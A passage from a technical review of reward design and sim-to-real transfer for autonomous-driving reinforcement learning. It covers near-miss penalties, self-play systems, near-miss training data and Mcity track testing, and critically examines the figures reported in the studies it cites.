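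Uddin and colleagues probably measured the collision rate and lane error before moving the policy to the new town, since removing the transfer step or the meta-training changes neither. They separately report 0.005 collisions per km in Town02 after the transfer. If the main collision rates do predate the transfer, the difference between 0.006 and 0.009 is evidence that the dense reward helps before the policy moves, and only the driving score is evidence about the transfer itself.

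That score doesn't consistently match CARLA's usual formula, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for infractions and so can't exceed 100. In Town10HD, 94.1% completion and a factor of 1.00 give the printed score of 94.1. In Town02, 84.1% completion and a factor of 0.94 should give about 79, but the printed score is 214.3. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because the ratio of printed to expected score varies between rows. The infraction factor doesn't match its own formula either, which gives 0.61 for the printed infraction rates. The scores may still rank the versions correctly, but the 9% gap has no clear meaning.

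The slides also omit the distance driven and the number of training runs. At these collision rates, each policy would have to drive roughly 6,700 km before the difference reached twice its standard error. Over that distance, the policy trained with one reward would crash about 40 times and the other about 60 times.

Even with better numbers, comparing the dense and event-only rewards would not isolate the effect of a near-miss term, because the event-only reward also drops the continuous feedback on lane position, progress and comfort. The balance between the terms matters too. When Uddin and colleagues raised the weight on progress from 0.3 to 0.5, collisions rose by 0.002 per km, two-thirds of the difference between the dense and event-only rewards.

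Their zero-shot test used a third town, Town05, where the full system reached its destination on every trip without a recorded infraction. It had succeeded on only 91.2% of trips in its training town, so the Town05 routes were probably easier. They report no event-only result for Town05 and leave transfer to real vehicles for future work.

### A dense-reward teacher and a sparse-reward student

Khanzada and Kwon (2025) argue in *Driving Beyond Privilege* that policies trained on dense rewards learn the quirks of the reward and then do poorly on unfamiliar roads. Their method is meant to keep the useful part of the training and discard the rest.

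The method first trains a teacher with a dense reward based on lane deviation, time-to-collision and progress. The teacher also learns a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. A student then learns its own world model, with an extra training term that pulls its predictions towards the teacher's. The student learns to drive from scratch, without copying the teacher's actions, and its reward depends only on whether it completes the task or fails.

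On unfamiliar lane-following routes in the same CARLA town, the student's success rate was about 23% higher than its teacher's in relative terms, with similar or better safety. On unfamiliar overtaking routes, Khanzada and Kwon report an improvement of up to 27 times, which is possible only if the teacher succeeded on less than 4% of trips. Elsewhere, the paper gives gains of up to 40–60% on unfamiliar overtaking routes, in a list of comparisons that includes the dense teacher. The two figures can't both describe the student's improvement over that teacher.

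A teacher that almost never manages to overtake on a new route has learned behavior too specific to its training routes. The experiment doesn't show whether the time-to-collision term caused this, because the lane and progress terms could also be responsible.

Dropping the dense reward from the student's training also removes the incentive to keep more distance than its simulator requires, even though the student may predict danger better than a policy trained from scratch. In the example of the parked van, it would still pass at 0.41 m, because better predictions don't make the simulator's small errors any larger. The method may therefore suit a term that helps the policy learn, but not a penalty meant to add margin for real roads.

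### Self-play with no penalty for closeness

In self-play, the policy being trained also drives the other vehicles, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. The best-known driving example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025). *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts Gigaflow's training at 1.6 billion simulated km. In a long test among copies of itself, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million km between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road.

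At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system that they hope to run on a real car in the city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, placing 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 m square. Each vehicle earns 0.25 for every waypoint it reaches, and a collision costs

penalty = C × (1 + 0.1v)

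where v is the speed in m/s and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that each vehicle receives at the start. With C = 1, a crash at 10 m/s costs 2, as much as a vehicle can earn from the eight waypoints of a full episode. Small terms at each time step encourage smooth driving in the middle of the lane, but no term depends on the distance to other vehicles.

Sisask and colleagues then moved the policy to CARLA, which has different roads, physics and drivers. The table compares their better model, a Transformer (a neural network that relates all the objects in view to one another), with the scores they list for Gigaflow. The infraction rates are presumably per kilometre, CARLA's usual unit.

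| Benchmark | Policy | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu | 29 | 0.02 | 2.20 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 93 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LAV | Tartu | 17 | 0.04 | 3.66 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu | 23 | 0.10 | 2.82 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 92 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The Tartu policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, even though its driving scores suggest complete failure. It had only 15 such collisions across all three benchmarks, so the rates are rough. At least in CARLA, avoiding collisions transferred much better than obeying traffic lights.

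Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. The training simulator penalizes a vehicle that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes when a vehicle has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction.

The other 16% were reward hacking. In training, the red line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so a vehicle can avoid the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the end of the line. If the inspected sample is typical, this behaviour alone accounts for 0.35 to 0.59 violations per km, far more than Gigaflow's total. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow's reward for traffic lights was very similar, and they have no explanation for its lower violation rate.

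A near-miss penalty could fail in both of these ways. One simulator might measure distance from bumper to bumper and another from centre to centre, so the same pass would count as safe in one and as a near-miss in the other. A penalty based only on vehicles in the car's own lane would leave the oncoming lane unpenalised, just as the red line does.

### Hidden errors in steering and acceleration

The Tartu policy could drive in CARLA only because its training vehicles didn't follow commands exactly. At the start of each episode, the training simulator gives every vehicle a steering gain and an acceleration gain, each between 0.9 and 1.1, and multiplies the vehicle's commands by them. A command for 10° of steering might produce 9° or 11°. The simulator also varies tyre grip, with a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3.

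The policy can't observe any of these values. The Transformer also has no memory of earlier moments, so it can't estimate its gain by comparing past commands with their results. It has to learn steering that works across the whole range. According to Sisask and colleagues, models trained without the two gains made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

This is unusually strong support for domain randomisation, since a variation of 10% made the difference between driving and not driving. However, Sisask and colleagues give no scores for the failed models and don't separate the effect of steering from that of acceleration. They also tested only control of the car and didn't measure safety margins, though in theory a policy that has to cope with uncertain steering should leave more room.

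Gigaflow also varied its vehicles' steering and acceleration, but it gave the values to the policy. Xiong and colleagues did the same over a wider range, from 0.5 to 1.5. A policy that receives these values can compensate for weak steering by turning the wheel further, while one that doesn't has to allow for error. Hiding the values is probably better for teaching caution, because a real car doesn't come with an exact figure for how its brakes will respond on a wet road.

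### Thin margins in recorded scenes

Sisask and colleagues also tested their policies in Waymax, a simulator that starts from real scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. A simple car-following rule controlled the other cars. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Replaying the human drivers' paths produced collisions in 0.61% of scenes, probably because the recorded positions contain errors.

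They then looked at 56 of their policies' failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the car | 20% |
| The car drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| The car turned away from a nearby edge and its rear end hit it | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or from the side braked and the car hit it | 14% |
| The car left too little room to the side when passing a vehicle | 13% |
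| The car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

In about 25 of the 56 failures, the car was too close to the road edge or to a vehicle it was passing. Another eight or so happened when somebody braked, and more following distance might have prevented some of those. Based on the van example, we would expect this pattern from a policy trained without a penalty for closeness, which gives a designer a concrete reason to try adding one.

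Gigaflow's result is the main objection to that reading. Its policy used nearly the same reward design as the Tartu policy, without a near-miss penalty, but it collided less often than the replayed human drivers. Its network was about ten times as large as Tartu's, and it trained on CARLA's maps. With enough experience among varied drivers, an event-only penalty may produce safe margins in tests like these.

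But both systems receive exact positions for the vehicles around them, in training and in testing. Neither Waymax nor the CARLA tests include errors that would reveal a thin safety margin on a real road, such as a position that is off by half a metre or a pedestrian detected a second late. Sisask and colleagues list this as a basic limitation and want to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training.

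### Drivers who share the same habits

Other drivers' behaviour is harder to randomise than steering. A designer can vary a steering gain by 10% in either direction, but there is no similar parameter for whether another driver will give way at a junction. Self-play avoids the need to write rules for other drivers by having copies of the policy drive among each other, but the copies can learn behaviour that works only with other copies.

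Sisask and colleagues tested a policy in 63 scenarios at junctions and roundabouts in Tartu. In each scenario, one vehicle arrives on the main road and another on a side road with a give-way line, and they would collide if both kept their speed. The policy controlled both vehicles and had no collisions, but in 59% of the scenarios the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed which vehicle gave way in only one scenario.

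A human driver on the main road expects to go first. A policy entering from the side road might pull out in front of that driver, who wasn't going to slow down. A near-miss penalty in self-play wouldn't necessarily correct this habit, because two copies of the policy can settle the order early and pass with enough room to avoid the penalty. The cars get too close only when the other driver follows a different convention.

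In CARLA, the policy sometimes tried to pass a vehicle when another was approaching. Both cars braked and then neither moved. These standoffs, along with stops in tight turns, left the car blocked in 17% of scenarios. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

Varying the copies' rewards helps to some extent. Because C is random, some training vehicles receive almost no penalty for a crash. Vehicles with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. The policy therefore meets careless drivers during training, but they are careless in one particular way and may still share the habit of giving way on the main road.

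### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, bring human habits into self-play with a model trained on recorded traffic. At each step, this reference model gives the probability that a human driver would take each available action. The algorithm then subtracts a cost for differing from those probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over actions of π(a) × ln(π(a) ÷ π_human(a))

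Here π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and π_human(a) is the reference model's probability. Suppose people in some situation brake 90% of the time and carry on 10%. A policy that does the same has a divergence of 0. One that brakes half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that brakes 10% of the time has 1.76. The policy can still depart from human behaviour when the other rewards are large enough.

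The anchor raised the score on a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. In the closest of several attempts, the distance from the human driver's path fell from 12.7 m to 4.1 m. The best imitation model scored higher, at 0.766, but Chang and colleagues report that their policy had fewer collisions. Rewarding the policy only for choosing likely human actions, without the divergence term, didn't help.

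An anchor like this could partly replace a near-miss penalty. The distances that people keep when passing others contain information about the road that the simulator lacks, so the designer doesn't have to guess a threshold of 1 m. However, the margin that suits a human driver isn't necessarily right for a car with different sensors and reaction times, and a model of human driving will also reproduce unsafe habits such as tailgating.

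The resemblance score isn't a safety measure either. Chang and colleagues point out that when sensor noise creates a false collision in a recording, simulated drivers score higher on the benchmark if they repeat it. They designed their policy mainly as traffic for testing other planners, and they didn't measure how much distance it keeps.

### Being hit by others

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with a near-miss penalty in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, before the large self-play systems. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their penalty is a distance hinge with a threshold of 1 m and a weight of 1, and a similar term applies near the road edge. In an otherwise identical system, replacing both terms with −1 for each crash or departure from the road led to more safety failures. They tested in the same kind of simulation they used for training, with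 other road users replaying their recorded paths.

In the hardest 1% of test scenes, the combined policy crashed or left the road 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an imitation policy. Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of each policy. The combined policy clipped something at its side in 8 of them, and the imitation policy in 16. But in 15 of the combined policy's failures, another road user ran into its car after the car had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 of the imitation policy's.

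The shares exaggerate the change, because the combined policy failed less often overall. Multiplying them by the failure rates on the hardest scenes suggests that clipping fell from about 1.7% of scenes to 0.5%, while being hit rose from about 0.6% to 1.0%. These figures are rough because the samples also include some slightly easier scenes. The penalty for closeness may well have caused the drop in clipping, but the policies differed in training method as well as reward.

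The combined policy was also slower, covering 88% of the human driver's distance across all test scenes, compared with 97% for the imitation policy. In a replay, the cars behind keep to their recorded speeds and run into anything that slows down in front of them. A real driver would usually brake, so the simulator overstates the risk of rear-end collisions, but a driver following too closely may not brake in time.

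### Streets rebuilt from camera footage

Transfer between simulators is easier when the policy receives exact positions than transfer to a road, where it depends on camera images. Some newer simulators rebuild recorded streets by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. The simulator can then draw the street from places the original camera never went, so the policy can leave the recorded path.

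*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 4,305 short recordings of risky, dense traffic in simulation. A policy that had already learned from 2,000 hours of human driving was trained on 3,968 of these scenes and tested on the other 337. It collided in 8.9% of the test scenes, while the best of three other imitation-trained systems collided in 27.0%. The test streets were new to the policy, but the physics and the reconstruction method were the same as in training.

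Gao and colleagues use a reward with no near-miss term. It penalises the car for hitting something or straying too far from the human driver's path or heading, and any of these ends the episode. They add what they call dense auxiliary objectives, which push the policy towards the actions it should have taken. If the car collides with something ahead, for example, the objective favours all actions that brake harder than the one taken. "Dense" refers here to the range of actions covered, since a narrowly avoided collision triggers neither a penalty nor an auxiliary objective.

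| Training after imitation | Scenes with a collision, of 337 |
|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 77 (22.9%) |
| Event penalties only | 84 (24.9%) |
| Auxiliary objectives only | 63 (18.7%) |
| Both | 30 (8.9%) |

The event penalties reduced collisions only when the policy also learned which way to change its behaviour. A near-miss penalty gives similar information, because braking a little earlier makes the penalty a little smaller. It could plausibly help here too, but Gao and colleagues didn't try one.

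The penalty for straying from the human path also mattered, as the collision rate rose from 8.9% to 15.1% without it. The other road users only replay their recordings, so the human path had already worked in exactly that traffic. The benefit might shrink if the other road users could react.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) move a policy further from its training world. They first train a teacher by self-play on exact positions, with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. A student then learns to imitate the teacher from simplified pictures in which every vehicle is a plain box. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that processes images, on pairs of real photographs and matching box pictures, and leave the part that plans the route unchanged.

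Rowe and colleagues tested the resulting network in HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructions of real streets, where it scored 38.5 out of 100. The same network trained by imitating people scored 35.7. With a simpler planner the difference was larger, 33.2 against 20.7. The driving skill carried over to the new images less well without the step that matches the network's internal representation of a photograph to that of the box scene. Leaving out that step lowered the simpler planner's score from 33.2 to 18.5.

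The paper also reports a time-to-collision score from a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, which provides some direct evidence about margins. When the car started from a disturbed position, the self-play version of the full planner scored 90.7 and the imitation version 88.0, where higher is safer. But with the simpler planner in undisturbed scenes, self-play scored 88.4 and imitation 95.6. Learning to avoid collisions in self-play therefore didn't reliably lead to safer spacing.

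### Traffic that tries to cause a collision

HUGSIM sorts its scenes into four levels of difficulty. At the highest, Extreme, other cars may try to hit the policy's car. Xiong and colleagues tested a self-play policy at this level, giving it either exact positions or camera images. The camera training data came from a different collection of recordings than the test scenes, with different sensors and locations. The table shows the policy's scores out of 1 and those of ECO, the strongest published system that learned from human driving.

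| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, exact positions | 0.780 | 0.497 | 0.639 | 0.185 |
| Self-play, camera images | 0.769 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.150 |
| ECO | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.255 |

Replacing exact positions with camera images lowered the overall score only from 0.520 to 0.490. Hostile traffic lowered it far more, even for the policy given every car's exact position, so better vision can't fix the problem. The self-play policies had met many collisions and near-misses in training, but these involved other copies of the policy driving to their own destinations, not cars deliberately steered at them.

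The low scores don't necessarily mean more crashes. Xiong and colleagues explain that their policy responds cautiously and often fails to complete the route, which lowers the score. Some of the attacks are also unrealistic, because the hostile cars pass through other vehicles on their way to a collision.

Rowe and colleagues saw the same result on this level, where their self-play policy scored 21.6 and the imitation policy 32.5. The imitation policy tended to drive fast, which happened to take it away from its attackers, while the self-play policy yielded to them and often got stuck. Training among copies of itself did little to prepare the policy for these attackers. In a comparison with the simpler planner, replacing self-play with ordinary single-car training lowered the Extreme score only from 24.6 to 24.3 and raised the Hard score from 13.1 to 15.1.

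When the policies did collide, however, the average impact speed over the whole test set was 1.95 m/s (7 km/h) for the self-play policy and 5.27 m/s (19 km/h) for the imitation policy. For the same vehicle, the slower impact has about one-seventh of the kinetic energy. That is a real safety benefit, but it may not show up in a score that rewards completed routes. Average impact speed can also fall because a policy adds many gentle bumps to the same number of serious crashes, so the comparison also needs the number of collisions at each speed.

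## Test-track evidence on training with near-miss data

A near-miss penalty changes the reward. A developer can instead keep the reward the same and train the policy on close calls selected from long stretches of uneventful driving. Researchers at the University of Michigan have worked on this approach for several years, and they report a large safety gain at Mcity, the university's closed test track in Ann Arbor.

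### Choosing near-misses instead of penalizing them

Suppose a simulated car swerves around a cyclist with 20 cm to spare. A distance penalty lowers the reward for that pass, so the policy learns to avoid it. If the developer instead keeps an event-only reward and adds the pass to the training data, it counts as a difficult situation that the car handled. In Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Mcity director Henry Liu similarly describes near-misses as situations the vehicle got through successfully, without a crash.

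Training on more near-miss data doesn't necessarily widen the car's margins. In the parked van example, the best margin in the simulator stays at 0.41 m however many close passes the training data includes, as long as the algorithm corrects for how often such passes occur. If the developer skips the correction, including 1,000 times too many collisions has about the same effect as multiplying the crash penalty by 1,000, which widens the margin only to 0.55 m.

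Near-miss data helps a policy learn how to respond when another car cuts in, because the policy trains on far more of these cases and uneventful driving adds less noise to each update.

### Removing the uneventful steps

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), developed the best-known version of this idea. "Dense" here describes the training data and has nothing to do with a dense penalty. The method edits each recorded drive before the algorithm learns from it:

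1. Simulate the drive and record every state, every action and the final reward.
2. For each state, calculate a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second.
3. Delete the states where a crash isn't a realistic possibility.
4. Join up the remaining states, so that each critical moment leads straight to the next.
5. Pass the final reward back along this shortened chain and update the policy.

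The deletion helps because of how the algorithm assigns credit. In its simplest form, it estimates the direction in which to adjust the policy as

g = R × (sum over steps of ∇ log π(a|s))

where R is the final reward and each term in the sum points towards making the action taken at that step more likely. If an action had no bearing on the outcome, its term averages out to zero over many drives. In any one batch it doesn't, so it adds noise.

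If a drive has 1,000 steps, seven of them critical, and the terms vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of their sum is proportional to the number of steps. Deleting the 993 non-critical steps therefore removes 99.3% of the variance. Without the deletion, the algorithm would need about 143 times as many drives to get an equally precise estimate.

Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car, with a reward of 20 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. Their method dropped 99.3% of the steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5% of the drives. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to make the car crash more often, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

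The estimate stays correct on average only if the deleted actions had no effect, but a careful driver's early actions often matter. A car at 50 km/h that brakes comfortably, at 2 m/s², has to start braking about 3.5 s before it would otherwise reach a stationary obstacle. A one-second filter deletes that moment, when gentle braking would have been enough, and keeps the emergency stop.

The same mismatch would matter to anyone who combined the method with a near-miss penalty. Kumar and colleagues' penalty starts at a time-to-collision of 4 s. If the filter deletes every state more than a second from a possible crash, the policy won't receive most of that penalty, so the filter has to keep every state in which the penalty applies. The developer would also have to correct for showing close calls more often, or the penalty would count for more than intended relative to progress and crashes.

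### Its first use was to test cars

Feng and colleagues trained hostile traffic, not a safer driver. They wanted to measure an automated car's crash rate without simulating hundreds of millions of trips. In their testing environment, the background vehicles mostly drive as people do, but selected vehicles make an adversarial move at selected moments. To keep the estimate honest, every crash counts only in proportion to how likely it was in ordinary traffic:

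weight = probability in ordinary traffic ÷ probability in the test

If a sequence of moves has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of occurring in ordinary traffic and a 1 in 50 chance in the test, a crash that results from it counts as 1/20,000 of a crash.

In 400 m tests on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the hostile tests and 0.000016% of the ordinary ones. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only about 91,000 in hostile traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The weighted results also matched ordinary traffic in crash types, impact speeds and the closeness of near-misses. The check on crashes is less exact than one might expect from 234 million ordinary tests, because at that rate they contain only about 37 crashes. The ordinary traffic was also simulated, based on recorded driving, so any error in that simulation carries over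 to the result.

Feng and colleagues suggested that the near-misses from these tests could speed up the training of automated cars, but left that for later work. A follow-up, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), adapted the learning method to overtaking scenarios, again for testing cars rather than training them.

### Opponents that try not to hit too hard

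Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) did use near-misses for training, though only in the CARLA simulator. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, they trained a car and its opponents in turns on a straight road. The opponents first learn to threaten the car while its policy stays fixed, then the car learns to cope while the opponents' policy stays fixed, and the cycle repeats.

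Their argument is that the most dangerous situation isn't the most useful one. A car can't learn to escape four others closing in from different directions, because there is no escape. Yang and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from educational psychology, where it means the tasks just beyond what a learner can manage alone. The opponents are supposed to keep the car in that zone, and their reward includes these terms:

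| Opponents' behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Keeping their distance | −1.5 × smallest distance to the car |
| Getting in the car's way | +10 per frame |
| Coming closer than before, at distance d | +10 × (1 − d/5) |
| Hitting the car | −0.01 × impulse |

Impulse measures how hard the vehicles hit each other. A bump that changes the speed of a 1,500 kg car by 1 m/s has an impulse of 1,500 newton-seconds. If the code uses those units, an opponent gets a penalty of 15 for the bump and a reward of 20 for getting in the car's way for two frames. So the opponents have a reason to make gentle contact, and the framework treats some light collisions as close to near-misses.

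The car's reward has no term for closeness. The reward falls by 40 for a collision and by smaller amounts for straying from a target speed, turning away from straight ahead or driving at a different speed from the other vehicles. The car has to learn to keep its distance because the opponents make small margins dangerous. In the van example, this is more like enlarging the simulated position error than adding a hinge penalty, and it has the same weakness, since the margin depends on how aggressive the opponents are.

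In tests with three opponents, averaged over three random seeds, collisions stayed mild during this training while the opponents got in the car's way for longer. Yang and colleagues report that the car and its opponents both improved. But they compared their opponents only with CARLA's autopilot and with vehicles trained to drive normally, not with opponents trained simply to cause crashes, so we can't tell how much the near-misses contributed. The collision rates are also hard to interpret, because they define them per second and per 100 m but later label them per scene and per minute.

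### The 2026 Michigan study

In a 2026 *Nature Communications* study, Liu's group and researchers from Tsinghua University trained a car's software on both crashes and near-misses. Michigan Engineering reports that the method improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%.

The study addresses what Liu calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure, simulate variations of it and train the policy until the failure goes away. Then another side of the same problem appears, or a new problem does. This can happen because one network produces all of the car's behaviour. If developers train it to brake harder for cars cutting in, it may also start braking for cars driving alongside.

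Redesigning the network takes a lot of resources, so developers usually add crash data instead. Liu argues that this omits near-misses and that they are at least as valuable. A plausible reason is that near-misses show what went wrong, as crashes do, but also show responses that worked and that retraining should preserve.

The other argument is that near-misses are more plentiful than crashes. According to Liu, they occur a thousand times as often in simulated testing. Feng and colleagues simulated ordinary highway traffic, in which the car crashed about once in 2.5 million km. At Liu's ratio, it would have a near-miss every 2,500 km. On the scale that Liu and Feng use, rarity would drop from 6.8 for crashes to 3.8 for near-misses.

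The number of near-misses per crash varies between sources, so the figure of a thousand is not a constant. The ratio was 11 in the 100-Car study and 1.6 in SHRP 2, and Liu (2023) gave a ratio of more than 100 in slides about recorded traffic.

The 90% is harder to interpret. The university published three accounts of the study, and none of them gives the details needed to judge it:

| Needed to judge the result | What the university's accounts give |
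|---|---|
| The policy it was compared with | Not stated |
| The measure of safety | "Safety performance", not defined |
| The number of runs or kilometres | Not stated |
| Results without near-miss data | Not stated |
| The share measured on the physical track | Not stated |

The baseline matters because a 90% improvement can still leave a car dangerous. If a car crashes 1,000 times as often as a human driver, cutting its crash rate by 90% still leaves it crashing 100 times as often as a human.

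The number of runs also matters. If the old policy crashed in 10 of 100 track runs and the new one in 1 of 100, the observed drop would be 90%, but a 95% interval for the true drop would be about 23% to 99%.

An overall improvement doesn't show that near-miss data solves the seesaw problem either. A policy might crash 95 times when other cars cut in and 5 times at roundabouts before retraining, then 3 and 7 times afterwards. Its total crashes would fall by 90%, but its crashes at roundabouts would rise by 40%. The researchers would need results for each type of failure, including types that the training didn't target.

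To isolate the effect of near-misses, researchers would need to train two policies for the same number of updates, one on crashes alone and the other on both crashes and near-misses. There are a thousand near-misses for every crash, so a comparison without that control could simply show that more data helps. Liu says combining the two improves performance "dramatically", but the accounts give no separate figure for near-misses.

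The sources also differ on where the 90% figure comes from. Michigan Engineering's article and Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026) both attribute it to testing at the Mcity facility, although a photo caption in the Michigan Engineering article gives "up to 90%". The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* doesn't specify where the team measured it. A separate assessment, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulated environment at the Mcity Test Facility as well as the physical track. The 90% figure could therefore come from real driving, simulation or a mixture.

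In July 2024, Michigan's traffic laboratory released *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), which may let other researchers check some of this. The code probably belongs to this study, because its title fits the seesaw problem and suggests that the method extends Feng and colleagues' approach from testing to training.

### A real car among virtual ones

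The Michigan researchers can test crashes on a track without damaging anything because the car is real but the other vehicles exist only in a traffic simulator. Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4 km highway track and at Mcity. As the car moves, the platform updates its position in the simulator, the virtual vehicles respond, and the car's software reacts to them as if they were on the track. Liu told Michigan Engineering (2023) that virtual vehicles let the team create difficult situations that rarely happen on the road.

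The car's cameras and laser scanners can't see a virtual vehicle, so the platform has to tell the software where it is. That determines which parts of the reality gap the test covers:

| Part of the reality gap | On the track with virtual traffic |
|---|---|
| Steering, brakes and tyres | Real |
| Delay between a command and the car's response | Real |
| The car's knowledge of its own position | Real |
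| Detection of other road users | Largely untested, because the simulator supplies them |
| Other drivers' behaviour | Simulated |
| Rain, glare and fog | Only as they happen to be on the day, and they can't hide a virtual car |

The link can add errors. If it lags by 0.1 s, a virtual car approaching at 14 m/s appears 1.4 m from its correct position, and testers will attribute the platform's error to the car under test.

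The parked-van example shows how much collision risk such a test could miss. Suppose the real error of 0.3 m has two independent sources, 0.2 m from steering and positioning and about 0.22 m from locating the van. (Independent errors add as squares, and 0.2² + 0.22² is about 0.3².) A track test with a virtual van in an exactly known position removes the second source. A policy that leaves 0.41 m would then hit about one van in 48 on the track, compared with one in 11 on the road. The test would show that the margin is far too thin, but it would understate the collision rate by a factor of about four.

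Developers could narrow that difference by adding detection errors to the virtual vehicles' positions. But they would need to know how large real errors are, and they can't measure that on the track without real objects.

Simulated drivers remain the larger uncertainty. To assess Autoware, Liu and colleagues built a virtual Mcity with signalized intersections and three roundabouts. Its human-like traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The team had no real data to check its traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against. A similar crash rate also doesn't show that a simulated driver would respond realistically to an automated car that hesitates or brakes early.

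In that simulation, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills. It followed other cars very cautiously, and in two-thirds of the tests with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, it kept more distance than necessary. But it crashed in 71% of the tests with an oncoming vehicle drifting into its lane and in 79% of those with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossing away from a crosswalk. Those tests deliberately include many high-risk cases, so the percentages aren't rates for ordinary driving. The results show that a driving system can keep generous margins around one type of hazard and still crash often with another, which an average margin would hide.

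The physical tests were much smaller. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed tests of two skills at several levels of risk, while the Lincoln running Autoware needed to improve at avoiding dangerous situations early. Liu and colleagues present these runs as a demonstration that the method works, not as a full assessment of either car.

Track time explains part of the difference in scale. Estimating a crash rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes. At one crash every 330 miles, a car would need 10,000 miles in ordinary virtual traffic, or about two months at 160 miles a day. If training cut the crash rate to a tenth, the same measurement would take 20 months. Researchers can shorten the test by using hostile traffic and weighting the crashes, but they then have to publish the weights or the weighted rate, because a raw count of crashes in hostile traffic is a poor measure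 of safety in ordinary driving.

Virtual traffic can also be used to train a real vehicle. *Multi-Vehicle Mixed-Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving* (2019) describes a small-scale version, with one real model car among 12 virtual cars and four virtual obstacles on a track with lanes 30 cm wide. Collisions were less frequent after training. The paper compares the same car before and after training, so it doesn't show whether using real steering and motors improved the policy in ways that more simulation wouldn't have.

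## Physical vehicles driven by policies trained in simulation

On a track with virtual traffic, the car does not have to detect other vehicles with its own sensors. Several groups have gone further and had simulation-trained policies drive physical vehicles past real obstacles. At least two of these policies were trained with a penalty for getting close to obstacles, but no trial compared the same policy trained with and without the penalty. The trials therefore show how often such policies fail on real vehicles, but not how much the penalty helped.

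In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński and colleagues trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator and then let it control a full-size car. The policy received images from one camera, plus a version of each image in which a neural network had labelled the road, vehicles and other parts of the scene. The researchers used labelled real images only to train this network, not the driving policy.

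### Turning a camera image into the simulator's map

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, two of the CARLA policies compared earlier, to a full-size electric Ford van. In CARLA, both policies received an exact overhead map from the simulator. The van has to build that map from a single forward camera, in three steps:

1. A neural network labels each pixel as road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian and so on.
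2. Software projects the labelled pixels onto the ground, assuming the ground is flat.
3. It writes the result into the format the policy expects, a grid of 192 by 192 cells covering a 20 m square, with 14 layers for different kinds of object.

The projection uses simple geometry:

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

The van's camera is 1.7 m above the ground, so the base of an obstacle 10 m ahead is 9.6° below the horizon. If the van's nose dips by 1° as it brakes for the obstacle, the software calculates an angle of 8.6° and estimates the distance as 11.2 m.

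Huang and colleagues compared the converted maps with exact ones for 200 CARLA images. They divided the area both maps assigned to an object by the area either map assigned to it, so a perfect match scores 1. Road scored 0.35, while vehicles and pedestrians scored less than 0.01. These scores don't measure how far the vehicles were misplaced, which is what matters for a learned margin.

### Turning the policy's commands into the van's

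The second conversion applies to the controls. A CARLA car with a wheelbase of 2.875 m follows a circle of 10 m radius when its front wheels turn by about 16°. The van's wheelbase is 3.67 m, so at the same angle it would turn too wide, with a radius of almost 13 m.

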